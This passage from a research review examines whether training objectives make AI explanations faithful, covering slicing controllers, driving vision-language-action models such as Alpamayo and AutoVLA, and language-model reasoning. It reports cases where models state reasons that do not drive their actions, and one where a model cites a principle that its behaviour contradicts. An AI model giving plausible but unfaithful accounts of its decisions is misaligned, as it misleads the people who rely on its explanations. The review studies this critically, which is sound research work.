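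The researchers used three simulated tasks, each with teams of three, four and five agents, and recorded 50 runs for each condition. They ran the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests described earlier, called positive and negative fidelity in the paper, by deleting connections between agents. They also measured unfaithfulness, which is how far the distribution of actions shifts when only the named connections remain. None of these scores was part of the training loss, so this is one of the few studies with an independent test of faithfulness.

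The benefit depended on the method that produced the explanation:

- AttentionExplainer simply reports the attention weights. Its explanations improved on every task and became the best of the three.
- GraphMask looks for the smallest set of connections that nearly preserves the output, and keeps or drops each one entirely. Its unfaithfulness fell, but its combined score on the deletion tests did not change noticeably, because sufficiency improved while comprehensiveness got worse.
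- GNNExplainer searches for a graded set of connections that carries as much information as possible about the output. Its results were mixed on both kinds of score.

It makes sense that AttentionExplainer gained most, because the network multiplies each message by its attention weight, so a message with a weight near zero can hardly affect the action. Training therefore simplified the policy in a way that this explainer's output shows directly. The weights could still be somewhat misleading, since a large weight on a message with little content matters less than it seems to.

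Kailas and colleagues conclude that the added loss costs little or no task performance. This holds for blind navigation, in which agents that can't sense one another must reach their goals without colliding. The success rate stayed at 99% for three agents, fell from 96% to 94% for four and rose from 80% to 90% for five. The results were less even when the team had to get through a narrow passage. In this table, each cell gives the result without the added loss and then with it:

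| Narrow passage | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 54.5 → 55.6 | 44.5 → 32.1 | 37.9 → 33.2 |
| Success rate | 100% → 100% | 69% → 100% | 91% → 99% |
| Runs without collisions between agents | 30% → 69% | 58% → 32% | 11% → 22% |
| Steps to finish | 45 → 49 | 120 → 120 | 85 → 100 |

The four-agent team reached its destination more reliably but collided in more runs and earned less reward. In a search task, teams of three and four also took longer on average to find the target, but times varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. An engineer who cares about collisions would need to check collision rates separately.

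### Rewarding concentrated attributions in mobile networks

A related idea has spread in research on mobile networks, where a controller must divide radio capacity among services, called slices, that have different needs. Rezazadeh, Chergui and Mangues-Bafalluy (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy 6G RAN Slicing*, simulated a base station with 100 blocks of capacity and three slices, whose latency limits were 10, 20 and 40 milliseconds. Each slice had an agent that observed the signal quality, the slice's traffic and the capacity left over by the other agents, and chose how many blocks to request.

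The explanation objective uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input is added to different combinations of the others. SHAP is a common method of estimating these values. Rezazadeh and colleagues converted the SHAP values $\alpha_l$ for each stored decision $k$ into shares, computed the entropy of the shares, and rewarded low entropy:

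$$p_l = \frac{e^{|\alpha_l|}}{\sum_{l'} e^{|\alpha_{l'}|}}, \qquad \mathcal{H}_k = -\sum_l p_l \log p_l, \qquad r_{\text{XRL}} = \frac{1}{\max_k \mathcal{H}_k}$$

The agent receives its task reward plus $\mu\, r_{\text{XRL}}$, where $\mu$ is the trade-off weight. The researchers regard a decision as certain when its attributions concentrate on few inputs.

A small calculation shows what this reward measures. Suppose the agent makes a single decision, and its attributions for signal quality, traffic and spare capacity are as follows:

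| Signal, traffic, capacity | Shares | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 0.91, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.37 | 2.73 |
| 0, 3, 0 | 0.05, 0.91, 0.05 | 0.37 | 2.73 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| 6, 3, 3 | 0.91, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.37 | 2.73 |

Attributions dominated by one input receive three times the reward of equal ones. The reward is the same whether the decision is attributed entirely to signal quality or entirely to traffic, so an agent that responded to traffic would get the full reward for a false explanation that names signal quality. If the agent weighed all three inputs equally, the only faithful explanation would get the lowest reward in the table.

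SHAP values are computed from the policy rather than reported by the agent. To the extent that the estimates are accurate, the reward pushes the agent to depend on fewer inputs. This makes the agent simpler to explain but may reduce its performance, because the number of blocks a slice needs depends on both its traffic and its signal quality.

The reward also depends on the size of the attributions. In both of the last two rows, signal quality has twice the attribution of each of the other inputs, but the reward is 2.7 times as large in the row with the larger values. SHAP values add up to the difference between the agent's output and its average output, so an agent could increase its reward just by varying its requests more widely.

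In the simulation, the median delay in the most urgent slice was 1.9 milliseconds with the explanation reward and 3.5 without it. Excluding outliers, the highest share of dropped traffic in another slice fell from 7.9% to 5.2%. Rezazadeh and colleagues attribute these gains to the explanation reward, but it isn't clear how it could produce them. They compute the bonus from a random batch of past decisions and add it to the reward for the next action, so it is already fixed when the agent chooses that action and can't directly favour actions with concentrated attributions. Training with a random bonus of similar size would show whether the explanations mattered.

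The researchers did not test faithfulness. They report that the agent's request depended mainly on signal quality early in training and mainly on traffic later. This shift is plausible, but they did not vary these inputs to confirm it.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable AI Framework for Dynamic Resource Management in Vehicular Network Slicing*, use Shapley values differently. Their controller serves five simulated vehicles from three base stations. It multiplies each input by an attention weight, and these weights serve as the explanation. From time to time during training, the researchers estimate each input's Shapley value for the expected return and add a loss for the mismatch:

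$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{DDPG}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(\hat\alpha_i - \hat\psi_i\big)^2$$

$L_{\text{DDPG}}$ is the learning algorithm's ordinary loss, $d$ is the number of inputs, and $\hat\alpha_i$ and $\hat\psi_i$ are the attention weight and Shapley value of input $i$, each scaled to sum to 1 across inputs. Unlike the entropy reward, this loss penalises attention to the wrong input. For example, if traffic has most of the Shapley value, concentrating attention on signal quality raises the loss.

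Sun and colleagues report that the share of urgent requests served well enough rose from 78.0% to 80.13%, and the share of high-bandwidth requests from 71.44% to 73.21%. Gains of about two percentage points could easily reflect differences between training runs. Sun and colleagues also tested the explanations by disturbing each input and measuring how much the controller's output changed. The correlation between this change and the attention weights was 0.17 for a controller with attention alone and 0.31 with the added loss. The measure improved even though it was not the training target, but a correlation of 0.31 means that the weights account for only about 9% of the variation in how much the output changed.

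Part of the reason may be that the Shapley values used in the loss concern the return, while the disturbance test concerns the action. An input can change which of two equally good base stations a vehicle uses without affecting the return. Attention weights also can't be negative, whereas a Shapley value is negative when an input lowers the expected return, so the two can't always match.

The most recent of these studies, Adeogun's *Explanation-Guided Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Joint Resource Allocation and Scheduling* (2026), again uses the entropy reward. It simulated ten small wireless networks in a factory, each of which had to choose a frequency band and decide which devices could transmit. A failure occurs when a device goes too long without a successful transmission. With four devices per network, the trained controllers reduced the probability of failure by 45.52% compared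 with random choices, while an idealised scheduler with perfect knowledge of the network reduced it by 46.67%.

This is an impressive result for the controller, but it provides no evidence about the explanation objective. Adeogun compared the controller only with conventional and random schedulers, not with the same controller trained without the explanation reward, so the reward could have helped, harmed or done nothing. Adeogun also did not test faithfulness. SHAP values rank interference and time to failure as the most important inputs, and Adeogun notes that this agrees with expert knowledge, which supports the plausibility of the explanation.

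### Policy graphs and answers to questions

Designers can also make a policy easier to summarise by changing what it observes in training. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced *abstract policy graphs*, which group similar states and show how likely the agent is to move from one group to another. A delivery robot's graph might have a group "on the pavement, path clear" with an arrow to "at the kerb". Using the graph to predict several steps ahead requires assuming that the next group depends only on the current one. The graph is less accurate when the agent acts differently in states within the same group.

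*ATA* (Abstract-Train-Abstract, 2025) addresses this during training. The policy learns from abstract states, each covering a range of exact ones, and the method then clusters the abstract states so that those in the same cluster lead to the same action. The resulting graphs had up to 26.63% higher fidelity than earlier ones, and users predicted the agent's actions 35.7% more accurately on average. Both measures test how well the graph predicts the policy's actions, but not whether it shows why the policy chose them.

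*ATA* reports competitive rewards, but coarse state abstractions can reduce return. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021) trained controllers with fine, intermediate and coarse abstractions. All three performed almost equally on Pendulum, where the controller swings up a pole, but finer abstractions gave better results on Cartpole and MountainCar. This may be because some tasks require different actions in states that a coarse abstraction merges.

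Zakershahrak (2025), in *Interpretable by Design*, built an agent that answers questions as well as acting. Separate parts of its network answer different kinds of question, such as which squares of a grid it can reach within a given number of moves, how far away a square is, or which of two goals is better. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha_{\text{control}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}} + \sum_q \alpha_q \frac{\mathcal{L}_q}{\text{EMA}[\mathcal{L}_q]} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}$$

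$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}}$ is the loss for learning to act, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}$ penalises contradictory answers, such as calling a square reachable in five moves but eight moves away. The method divides each question's loss $\mathcal{L}_q$ by its recent average (EMA). If distance errors are typically around 8 and errors about goals around 0.2, dividing brings both terms to roughly 1, so neither dominates merely because of its units. This partly solves the problem that fixed weights have, but the designer still chooses the $\alpha$ values, and nothing guarantees a minimum return.

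| Training | Return | Accuracy on reachable squares | Average error in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting only | 0.89 | 0.72 | 8.4 |
| Questions only | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.2 |
| Both | 0.82 | 0.97 | 2.1 |

Training on both objectives made the answers much better but reduced the return by about 8%. Zakershahrak emphasises that the agent trained only on questions about its surroundings answered them almost perfectly but acted badly, and infers that knowledge and control need different internal representations. A simpler explanation is that this agent was not trained to earn rewards.

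The scoring program compares the answers with the true layout of the grid, so high accuracy means the agent is right about the world. It doesn't mean the answers are faithful, because a robot may correctly answer that the loading dock is ten moves away while choosing its route for some other reason. To test faithfulness, a researcher could change the agent's internal estimate of a distance and see whether its route changed too.

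### From small simulations to large models

Small simulations are well suited to finding causes. A researcher can train many copies of a controller that differ only in the explanation objective, and can replace the explanations with irrelevant ones, as Lampinen and colleagues did. Some of the missing tests of faithfulness would be easy to run. A slice controller with three inputs is simple enough for a researcher to vary each input across its whole range, record every request, and compare the results with the attributions. Shuffling the attributions among the inputs would leave the entropy reward unchanged, which would confirm that the reward does not distinguish a correct explanation from an incorrect one.

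The size of the effects may not carry over to large models. Lampinen and colleagues' agents started without any language and learned the meanings of words such as "shape" alongside the task. The sentences may have helped so much because they supplied concepts that the agents lacked. A large language model has such concepts before the training begins. In the 2023 follow-up, language models trained without an explanation objective generalised on odd-one-out tasks when their prompts contained explanations or worked reasoning.

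The simulator generated each task, so it could also supply the correct explanation in every episode. No such explanations are available for ordinary traffic or open-ended questions, so training there relies on people or learned judges, who can rate a convincing explanation above a true one. Experiments with perfect explanations can't show how a large model would respond to training on those ratings.

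Lampinen and colleagues could remove the part of the network that predicted sentences without changing what the trained agent did. But when a model writes its reasons before it acts, the text becomes part of the input it uses to choose the action, so training that changes the text can immediately change the action.

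## Experiments on driving models that state their reasons

A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and outputs actions. Developers usually start from a model that can already answer questions about pictures, then train it on recordings of people driving cars or operating robots. Some of these models write a reason before each action. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), researchers used other models to add plans, sub-tasks and visual details to existing recordings as text, then trained the robot's model to predict that text followed by the action. The reasons therefore came from software that analysed the recordings afterwards, and may differ from those of the people who operated the robots.

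NVIDIA's driving model, which the company presents in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), works in three steps:

1. It converts images from two front cameras and the car's recent motion into tokens, the units that a language model processes.
2. It writes a reason of about 40 tokens, for example that the car should move slightly right because a stopped truck blocks the left side of the lane.
3. A second network, the decoder, reads the internal state that the language model built up in the first two steps and outputs a path for the next six seconds.

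This takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write the reason. The decoder also has access to the images, so it could compute a good path without using the reason.

Experiments on driving models rarely measure return. They usually report the *average displacement error* (ADE), the average distance between the points of the predicted path and those of the path that the recorded driver took:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert a_t - a^*_t \rVert$$

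Here $a_t$ is the predicted position at step $t$, $a^*_t$ is the recorded one, and $T$ is the number of points. If three points are off by 0, 1 and 5 metres, the ADE is 2 metres. ADE measures how closely the model imitates the recorded driver, so a car that waits behind a cyclist whom the driver overtook gets a high error even if waiting was safe. Most tests are *open-loop*, meaning that no car follows the predicted path, so the model never has to recover from its own mistakes.

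### Whether reasons help in training or at run time

Models that learn to write reasons often drive better. NVIDIA trained one model on recorded paths alone and another on paths with reasons, then took the best of six predicted paths for each scene. The reasons reduced the average error from 0.994 to 0.868 metres in difficult scenes and from 0.834 to 0.794 metres in ordinary ones. Both models also drove a car in 75 simulated scenarios. The model with reasons left the road in 11% of them and the other in 17%. However, the two models scored almost the same (0.87 and 0.86) for distance driven between incidents when only close encounters that were the car's own fault were counted.

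Such gains could arise because the model acts on its reasons, or because learning to write them improved its internal representations. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, separated these explanations with robot arms. They compared a model that always wrote its reasons with several alternatives, none of which wrote reasons at run time:

- *Pre-training.* The model learned to write reasons first and to act afterwards. Success on simulated tasks rose by 5.4% over a model trained without reasons.
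- *Co-training.* The model learned both at once from separate examples. Success rose by 1.9%.
- *Scaffolding.* The model received reasons as input in some training examples but did not learn to write them. Success rose by 2.9%.
- *Dropout.* The model learned to write a reason and then act, but some training examples left the reason out. It succeeded in 89.4% of standard simulated trials, compared with 90.8% for the model that always wrote its reasons.
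- *Filler.* The model received meaningless extra tokens, which gave it more computation but no information. Success fell by 3.8%.

In the simulation, most of the benefit came from training. Writing reasons mattered more on a real robot with more varied tasks. When Chen and colleagues had the dropout model write reasons again, it picked up fewer wrong objects and hit fewer obstacles. The model that always wrote reasons performed best on the robot, but it chose only about one action per second, about a third as many as the alternatives.

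A performance gain from reasons is therefore weak evidence that a model acts on them. Co-training had only a limited benefit, although it resembles the side-task training of Lampinen and colleagues, which greatly helped small agents. Chen and colleagues suspect that their model learned to write reasons and choose actions with largely separate parameters. If so, this separation would explain the limited benefit and also make the reasons a poor guide to the actions.

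Song and colleagues proposed a general version of this idea for driving, the *reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis*. As described in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026), Song's team trained driving models with and without written reasoning, images and certain text inputs. Planning could remain strong without the reasoning or even the images, but it got worse without the text inputs. The team concluded that the reasoning is a by-product of planning and does not cause it. But Manalu and colleagues point out that comparing models trained on different information can't show whether a trained model uses the reasons it writes. Testing that requires changing a model's stated reason and checking whether its planned path changes.

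### Rewarding reasons and their match with the path

In the comparisons so far, models learned reasons by imitation. NVIDIA went on to use them as an explanation objective, training a small version of its model (0.5 billion parameters) by reinforcement learning. The model generated several reasons and paths for each scene, and training favoured those with above-average rewards. The reward had three components:

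- *Reasoning quality.* A large reasoning model compared the reason with a reference for the same scene and gave it between 0 and 5 points.
- *Reasoning-action consistency.* A program translated the path into simple manoeuvres, such as braking or steering left, and extracted the intended manoeuvre from the text. The reward was 1 if speed and steering both matched. It was 0 otherwise, including when the program could not interpret the text.
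- *Path quality.* A formula penalised distance from the recorded path, collisions and jerky motion.

People or a language model wrote the reference reasons to explain what a human driver did, after seeing how the recording continued. The quality reward therefore measures how closely the model's reasons resemble an outsider's explanation of someone else's driving, so it is a plausibility objective.

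| Rewards used | ADE | Reasoning score | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Quality | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Quality and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Quality, consistency and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

With the quality reward alone, the reasons scored much better but matched the car's path less often, and the path got slightly worse. *Alpamayo-R1* attributes this to fluent explanations that do not lead to coherent actions. Adding the consistency reward undid both declines and brought the path error below the original model's.

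Rewarding consistency made the paths more accurate, probably because the quality reward pulls the text towards an explanation of what the human driver did, while the consistency reward pulls the path towards the text. Together they bring the model's path closer to the human driver's, and ADE measures the distance between the two. A consistency reward without good reference reasons might not have this effect, since a model can also earn it by choosing a path first and then describing that path accurately. NVIDIA did not report a run with the consistency reward alone.

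The gains in the reasoning score are also less independent than they look, because the same type of critic supplied both the reward and the final score. Foutter and colleagues also had a human annotator compare the larger Alpamayo models' reasons from before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes, with more mixed results. Sideways error fell most reliably where the annotator preferred the new reason, but paths often improved even where the reason had stayed the same or become worse.

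### Pinocchio's five checks

Foutter and colleagues argued that matching the reason to the action is too weak a requirement, because the steps in between can still be false or disconnected. They built the critic Pinocchio in 2026 to check more of the chain. Their driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification for its next move and a pair of labels such as "yield, lane keeping", then outputs 24 points of a path. Pinocchio estimates the probability that each of these pairs is consistent:

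- the camera image and the scene description
- the scene description and the justification
- the justification and the labels
- the labels and the path
- the justification and the path

The last check catches cases where the justification says the car will brake but the path has it speed up, even if the labels are vague enough to fit both. The second check has a gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, labelled the critic's training data under instructions to compare the justification with the image and ignore the scene description, so a justification that mentions a real cyclist missing from the description could pass.

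The researchers state their goal as a constrained problem, with a minimum level of consistency for each pair:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\text{ADE}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[R(u,v)\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon_{u,v} \ \text{ for every pair } (u,v)$$

$R(u,v)$ is 1 if the pair is consistent and 0 if not, and $\epsilon_{u,v}$ is the share of failures that the designer will accept. Nobody can observe $R$ directly during training, so they replace it with the critic's estimate $c(u,v)$ and turn the constraints into a weighted sum by Lagrangian relaxation:

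$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\text{ADE} + \sum_{(u,v)} \lambda_{u,v} \log c(u,v)\Big]$$

In the experiments, the researchers kept the weights $\lambda_{u,v}$ fixed and equal and left automatic adjustment to future work, so nothing enforced the minimum levels. If the minimum success rate had been 90% for every check, the trained model would have missed it on four of the five.

Because of the logarithm, a single very low probability lowers the sum sharply. If the critic gives all five pairs a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.53. If it gives four of them 0.99 and the fifth 0.01, the sum is −4.65. With equal weights, raising the fifth to 0.99 has the same effect as reducing the ADE by 4.6 metres, which is more than the model's average error. As with any fixed weight, this equivalence depends on the units.

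### Why passing the checks is necessary but not sufficient

Foutter and colleagues call a policy *mechanistically faithful* if information reaches the path only through the written steps, and each step depends only on the one before. In such a policy, changing the label "lane keeping" to "turn right" must produce a right turn, even if the camera shows a straight road.

They prove that if a policy is faithful in this sense and the checks make no mistakes, every explanation it writes passes all five checks. Each step in the chain comes from the previous one, so the two should be consistent. Steps further apart are connected only through the steps between them, so they should be consistent too. An explanation that fails a check therefore shows that the policy is unfaithful.

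A model's text can fit its path even if the model ignores the text when choosing the path. Such a model would pass every check that the text and path agree, although overwriting the text would not change the path.

The proof also assumes that each step follows from the previous one according to the ordinary meaning of the words. Without this assumption, a model's path could depend entirely on its labels, as the definition requires, and still disagree with them. For example, the model could always steer right after writing "left".

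The definition is probably too strict for a useful driving model. There are fewer than a hundred possible pairs of labels. If the path depended only on these labels, the car would steer the same way, apart from random variation, whenever the model wrote "lane keeping" at a steady speed, whether the road was straight or curved. A more realistic requirement would be that the text determines the manoeuvre and the image determines how the car carries it out.

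### What Pinocchio changed

The researchers trained models on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested them on roughly 20,000 from Germany. The table compares Pinocchio with imitation alone and with four other rewards. Gemini judged the consistency of the results.

| Training | ADE | Passed all five checks | Scene matched image | Path matched justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.117 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
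| Reward for accurate paths | 4.169 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Reward for resembling expert reasons | 4.282 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Reward for reasons that predict the answer | 5.546 m | 25.0% | 45.7% | 38.0% |
| Reward based on swapping reasons | 4.196 m | 43.9% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Pinocchio | 4.324 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

Compared with training for accurate paths alone, Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 percentage points but also increased the path error by 0.155 metres, or 3.7%. Foutter and colleagues report an increase in error of about 5%, but it works out from their figures as 3.7% for Germany and 3.0% for the American test scenes.

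Rewarding only resemblance to expert reasons, much as NVIDIA had done, achieved 14 of the 18 points gained with Pinocchio's five checks, with a smaller increase in error. This simpler reward also produced more accurate scene descriptions, though Pinocchio was better at matching the path to the text. The researchers note that Pinocchio's critic was least accurate on the two checks where the simpler reward did better, so the critic's weaknesses seem to have carried over into training.

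The comparison is less independent because Gemini wrote the example reasons that all the models first learned from, labelled the data that trained Pinocchio, and judged the final results. The Pinocchio model was therefore the only one trained with feedback that imitates the final judge's. Gemini is a reasonable judge of these explanations, since it agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. But if it tends to accept a certain kind of vague justification, training with Pinocchio would encourage that kind.

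The consistency scores also don't measure whether the text influenced the path. The reward based on swapping reasons targeted this influence more directly by intervening on the reasons. It hardly changed consistency, but it might have made paths depend more on the text without affecting the scores. An intervention test on all six models would have helped check this.

The nearest thing to one was a test in which Gemini added hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to images of 66 of the German scenes, then judged whether the model's stated reason and path were appropriate responses. The Pinocchio model's reason was appropriate in 18.2% of scenes and its path in 31.8%. Both were appropriate, and the reason explained the manoeuvre, in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, a later NVIDIA model. Foutter and colleagues describe Pinocchio's result as a 1.6-fold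 improvement, but the difference is between five scenes and three, which could easily be chance.

The Pinocchio model's path responded to the hazard in 21 scenes, and in five of these the judge found a reason that accounted for the response. The model's reason responded to the hazard in 12 scenes, so if reason and path had reacted independently, both would have responded in about four. Five is hardly more, although the judge's criterion was stricter than both responding. The images were artificial and the sample was small, but the test offers little evidence that the model used its reasons to avoid hazards.

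### Editing the reason and watching the path

Manalu and colleagues ran the missing type of test on four published driving models. After each model wrote its reason, they edited the text and had the model compute a new path from the edited text and the same images. They measured how far the path moved and subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase that kept the meaning. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the camera images.

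The table gives the average shift in metres for three of the models on the same 349 driving events. The bottom row shows how often a path ended on the side stated in the unedited reason.

| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason deleted | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Reason replaced by dots | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Decision taken from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
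| Decision negated | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Decision rewritten to a different one | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |
| Path ended on the stated side | 66 of 74 | 59 of 121 | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's path usually agreed with its stated reason. On a second dataset, the path matched the stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes. But changing the decision in the text altered the path much less than deleting the text did. The path seems to depend on having some text in that position, but very little on which manoeuvre the text describes. The fourth model, ORION, behaved similarly. The method may partly explain AutoVLA's weak response, because the researchers edited only the part of its reasoning that justified the action, and the rest could still have pointed to the original decision.

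Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. All three changes to the decision moved its path by around half a metre or more, but the path contradicted the stated direction in 84 of 155 scenes. Deleting the reason had barely more effect than paraphrasing it. So in ordinary driving the model hardly relies on its reason, although a false one can alter its path. Even the most effective edit moved the path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

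A driving model's stated reason can affect its path without agreeing with it. The two can also agree without either affecting the other, if they have a common cause. For example, AutoVLA receives driving instructions. If the instruction is to turn left, the model can write "turn left" and steer left without using what it wrote to choose the path. Rewarding consistency can strengthen this kind of agreement without making the path depend on the stated reason.

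A path can also depend on a reason without agreeing with it. Suppose the road curves so that a car staying in its lane ends up three metres to the right of its current heading. The text "move left" shifts the end of the path half a metre to the left, and "move right" shifts it half a metre to the right. Swapping the two texts moves the end by a metre, so the path depends on the text, but both paths still end to the right of the original heading.

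This example also shows a weakness in the direction test, which checks only which side the path ends on. The model wrote "move left" and the car did move left within its lane, yet the test would count a contradiction. In their labelling instructions, Foutter and colleagues warn that a path on a curving road shifts sideways even when the car keeps its lane. Judging by Manalu and colleagues' examples, Alpamayo's reasons often mention small movements around obstacles, so the count of 84 contradictions may be too high. Measuring movement relative to the lane would settle this. Some of the contradictions are certainly real. In one scene, removing an object from the image changed the model's reason from moving right to moving left, while the path stayed about the same.

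In more than 400 cases across three models, Manalu and colleagues removed from the image the object that the model had named as its reason. The new reasons never referred to the removed object as if it were still there, so the text depends on the image. But this would also be true if the text were only a description, and the new path did not always match the newly stated manoeuvre.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found no sign that Alpamayo-1.5's path depends on its stated reasons. They took a scene in which a car accelerates through a green light and inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning left and other manoeuvres. The model's path did not noticeably change, even when they hid the images and the car's past motion. A second driving model, OpenREAD, responded to the inserted reasons only after they hid the images. They judged this single scene by looking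 at plotted paths, whereas Manalu and colleagues averaged over hundreds of scenes. An average shift of 0.6 metres could come from many scenes in which the path does not change and a few in which it changes a lot.

These results only partly fit the decoupling hypothesis. For AutoVLA and ORION, the stated decision looks largely like a by-product. For Alpamayo-1.5, the decision has some causal influence on the path, though much less than the images do.

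### Why the two Alpamayo models don't isolate the consistency reward

According to Manalu and colleagues, the released Alpamayo-R1 learned only by imitation, while Alpamayo-1.5 has the same architecture and also went through reinforcement learning. Comparing the two can't establish whether the consistency reward made the newer model more sensitive to its reasons but failed to make it follow them, because NVIDIA's method combines rewards for the reason, the path and their consistency, and no released version leaves out only one of these. Rewarding accurate paths alone might have had the same effect.

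NVIDIA's published gain in consistency, from 0.62 to 0.85, also came from the 0.5-billion-parameter model, while Alpamayo-1.5 has about 10 billion parameters. NVIDIA's program measured consistency by comparing manoeuvres at the level of steering and speed, whereas Manalu and colleagues compared endpoints.

The rewards in reinforcement learning adjust how the language model writes the path as a series of tokens, but on the road the separate decoder produces the path. A model could therefore learn to make its path tokens agree with its reasons without the decoder's paths also coming to agree with them. Comparing the two kinds of path for the same reason could test this.

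### A large loss in answering questions

Post-training can also affect what a model is able to explain. Chembu and colleagues wrote 7,285 questions about causes in recorded street scenes. Some concern objects that affect the car now, such as a green light. Others concern objects that could soon affect it, such as a pedestrian at the kerb, or that are visible but irrelevant, such as a parked van. The researchers compared driving models with the general-purpose models they were built from:

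| Driving model | General model's accuracy | Driving model's accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenREAD | 66.04% | 63.76% | −2.3 |
| RecogDrive | 62.91% | 54.25% | −8.7 |
| UniDrive-VLA | 66.04% | 54.87% | −11.2 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 70.56% | 36.86% | −33.7 |

Chembu and colleagues suggest that NVIDIA's consistency reward caused Alpamayo's unusually large loss. They argue that the reward favours explanations that fit the car's typical paths. Correct answers about unusual or hypothetical situations don't fit those paths, so training would discourage the kind of reasoning behind them. OpenREAD supports this idea, because its training rewarded correct answers to open-ended questions separately from driving accuracy, and it lost only 2.3 points. RecogDrive's reinforcement learning adjusted only the network that plans the path, not the language model, so RecogDrive's loss must have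 come from an earlier stage.

The researchers present this as a hypothesis because it is based on three models trained by reinforcement learning, and they did not retrain any of them with a different reward. The models also differ in their data and architecture, and RecogDrive's figure compares it with a newer version of the model it was built from.

Alpamayo scored 36.86% on these questions, below the 45.8% that random guessing would achieve. A model that had only lost its understanding of causes should do about as well as guessing, so the lower score suggests another problem, such as a habit of giving the same answer or a failure to answer in the required format. The researchers marked an answer wrong if their program couldn't read it. After training on hundreds of thousands of short driving explanations, the model may have become bad at answering multiple-choice questions.

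Despite the loss, Alpamayo-1.5 had the fourth-lowest path error of the benchmark's 13 models, and across all of them path error was almost uncorrelated with accuracy on the questions. Testing the released Alpamayo-R1 on the same questions would show how much of the loss was already present before reinforcement learning. If R1 scores about as badly as Alpamayo-1.5, the consistency reward probably did not cause the loss.

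## Experiments on the written reasoning of language models

A language model that answers in text has no separate decoder like the one that produces a driving model's path. The same network writes the reasoning and then the answer, one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. Such a model is a policy in the same sense as the delivery robot's. Its observation is the prompt plus the text so far, its action is the next token, and its return is the reward for the finished answer. For a prompt $x$, reasoning $z$ and output $o$,

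$$\pi(z, o \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\;\pi(o \mid x, z)$$

The reasoning is an output of the policy in the first factor, where people can read it as an explanation, and an input to the answer in the second. How much the answer depends on the reasoning varies by task. In a long multiplication, the model needs the intermediate results it writes down. On an easy question, it may not need the text at all, and the answer can then depend as little on the text as many driving models' paths do on their stated reasons.

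### Predicting behaviour from an explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure faithfulness by how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Their test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers take a similar case from the same dataset, differing in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
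3. A second model predicts how the first will answer the new case. It knows the first model's original answer but not the explanation. It then predicts again with the explanation.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the first model's actual answer.

Over many cases, this gives two accuracies, from which they calculate the *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

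Suppose the observer predicts 80 of 100 answers correctly without the explanations and 86 with them. The explanations fixed 6 of the 20 errors, so the NSG is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. If accuracy had instead fallen to 76%, the NSG would be −20%, meaning the explanations misled the observer.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models current in early 2026 on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. All 18 had a positive NSG, from 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack. However, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observer models to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not actively intervening,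 but swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

Using real cases keeps the test realistic but also preserves coincidences in the data, so the measure can miss false explanations. The robot that brakes for stripes but reports "pedestrian ahead" would pass unless one of the cases showed people away from a crossing or a crossing with no people.

### Training models to name what influenced them

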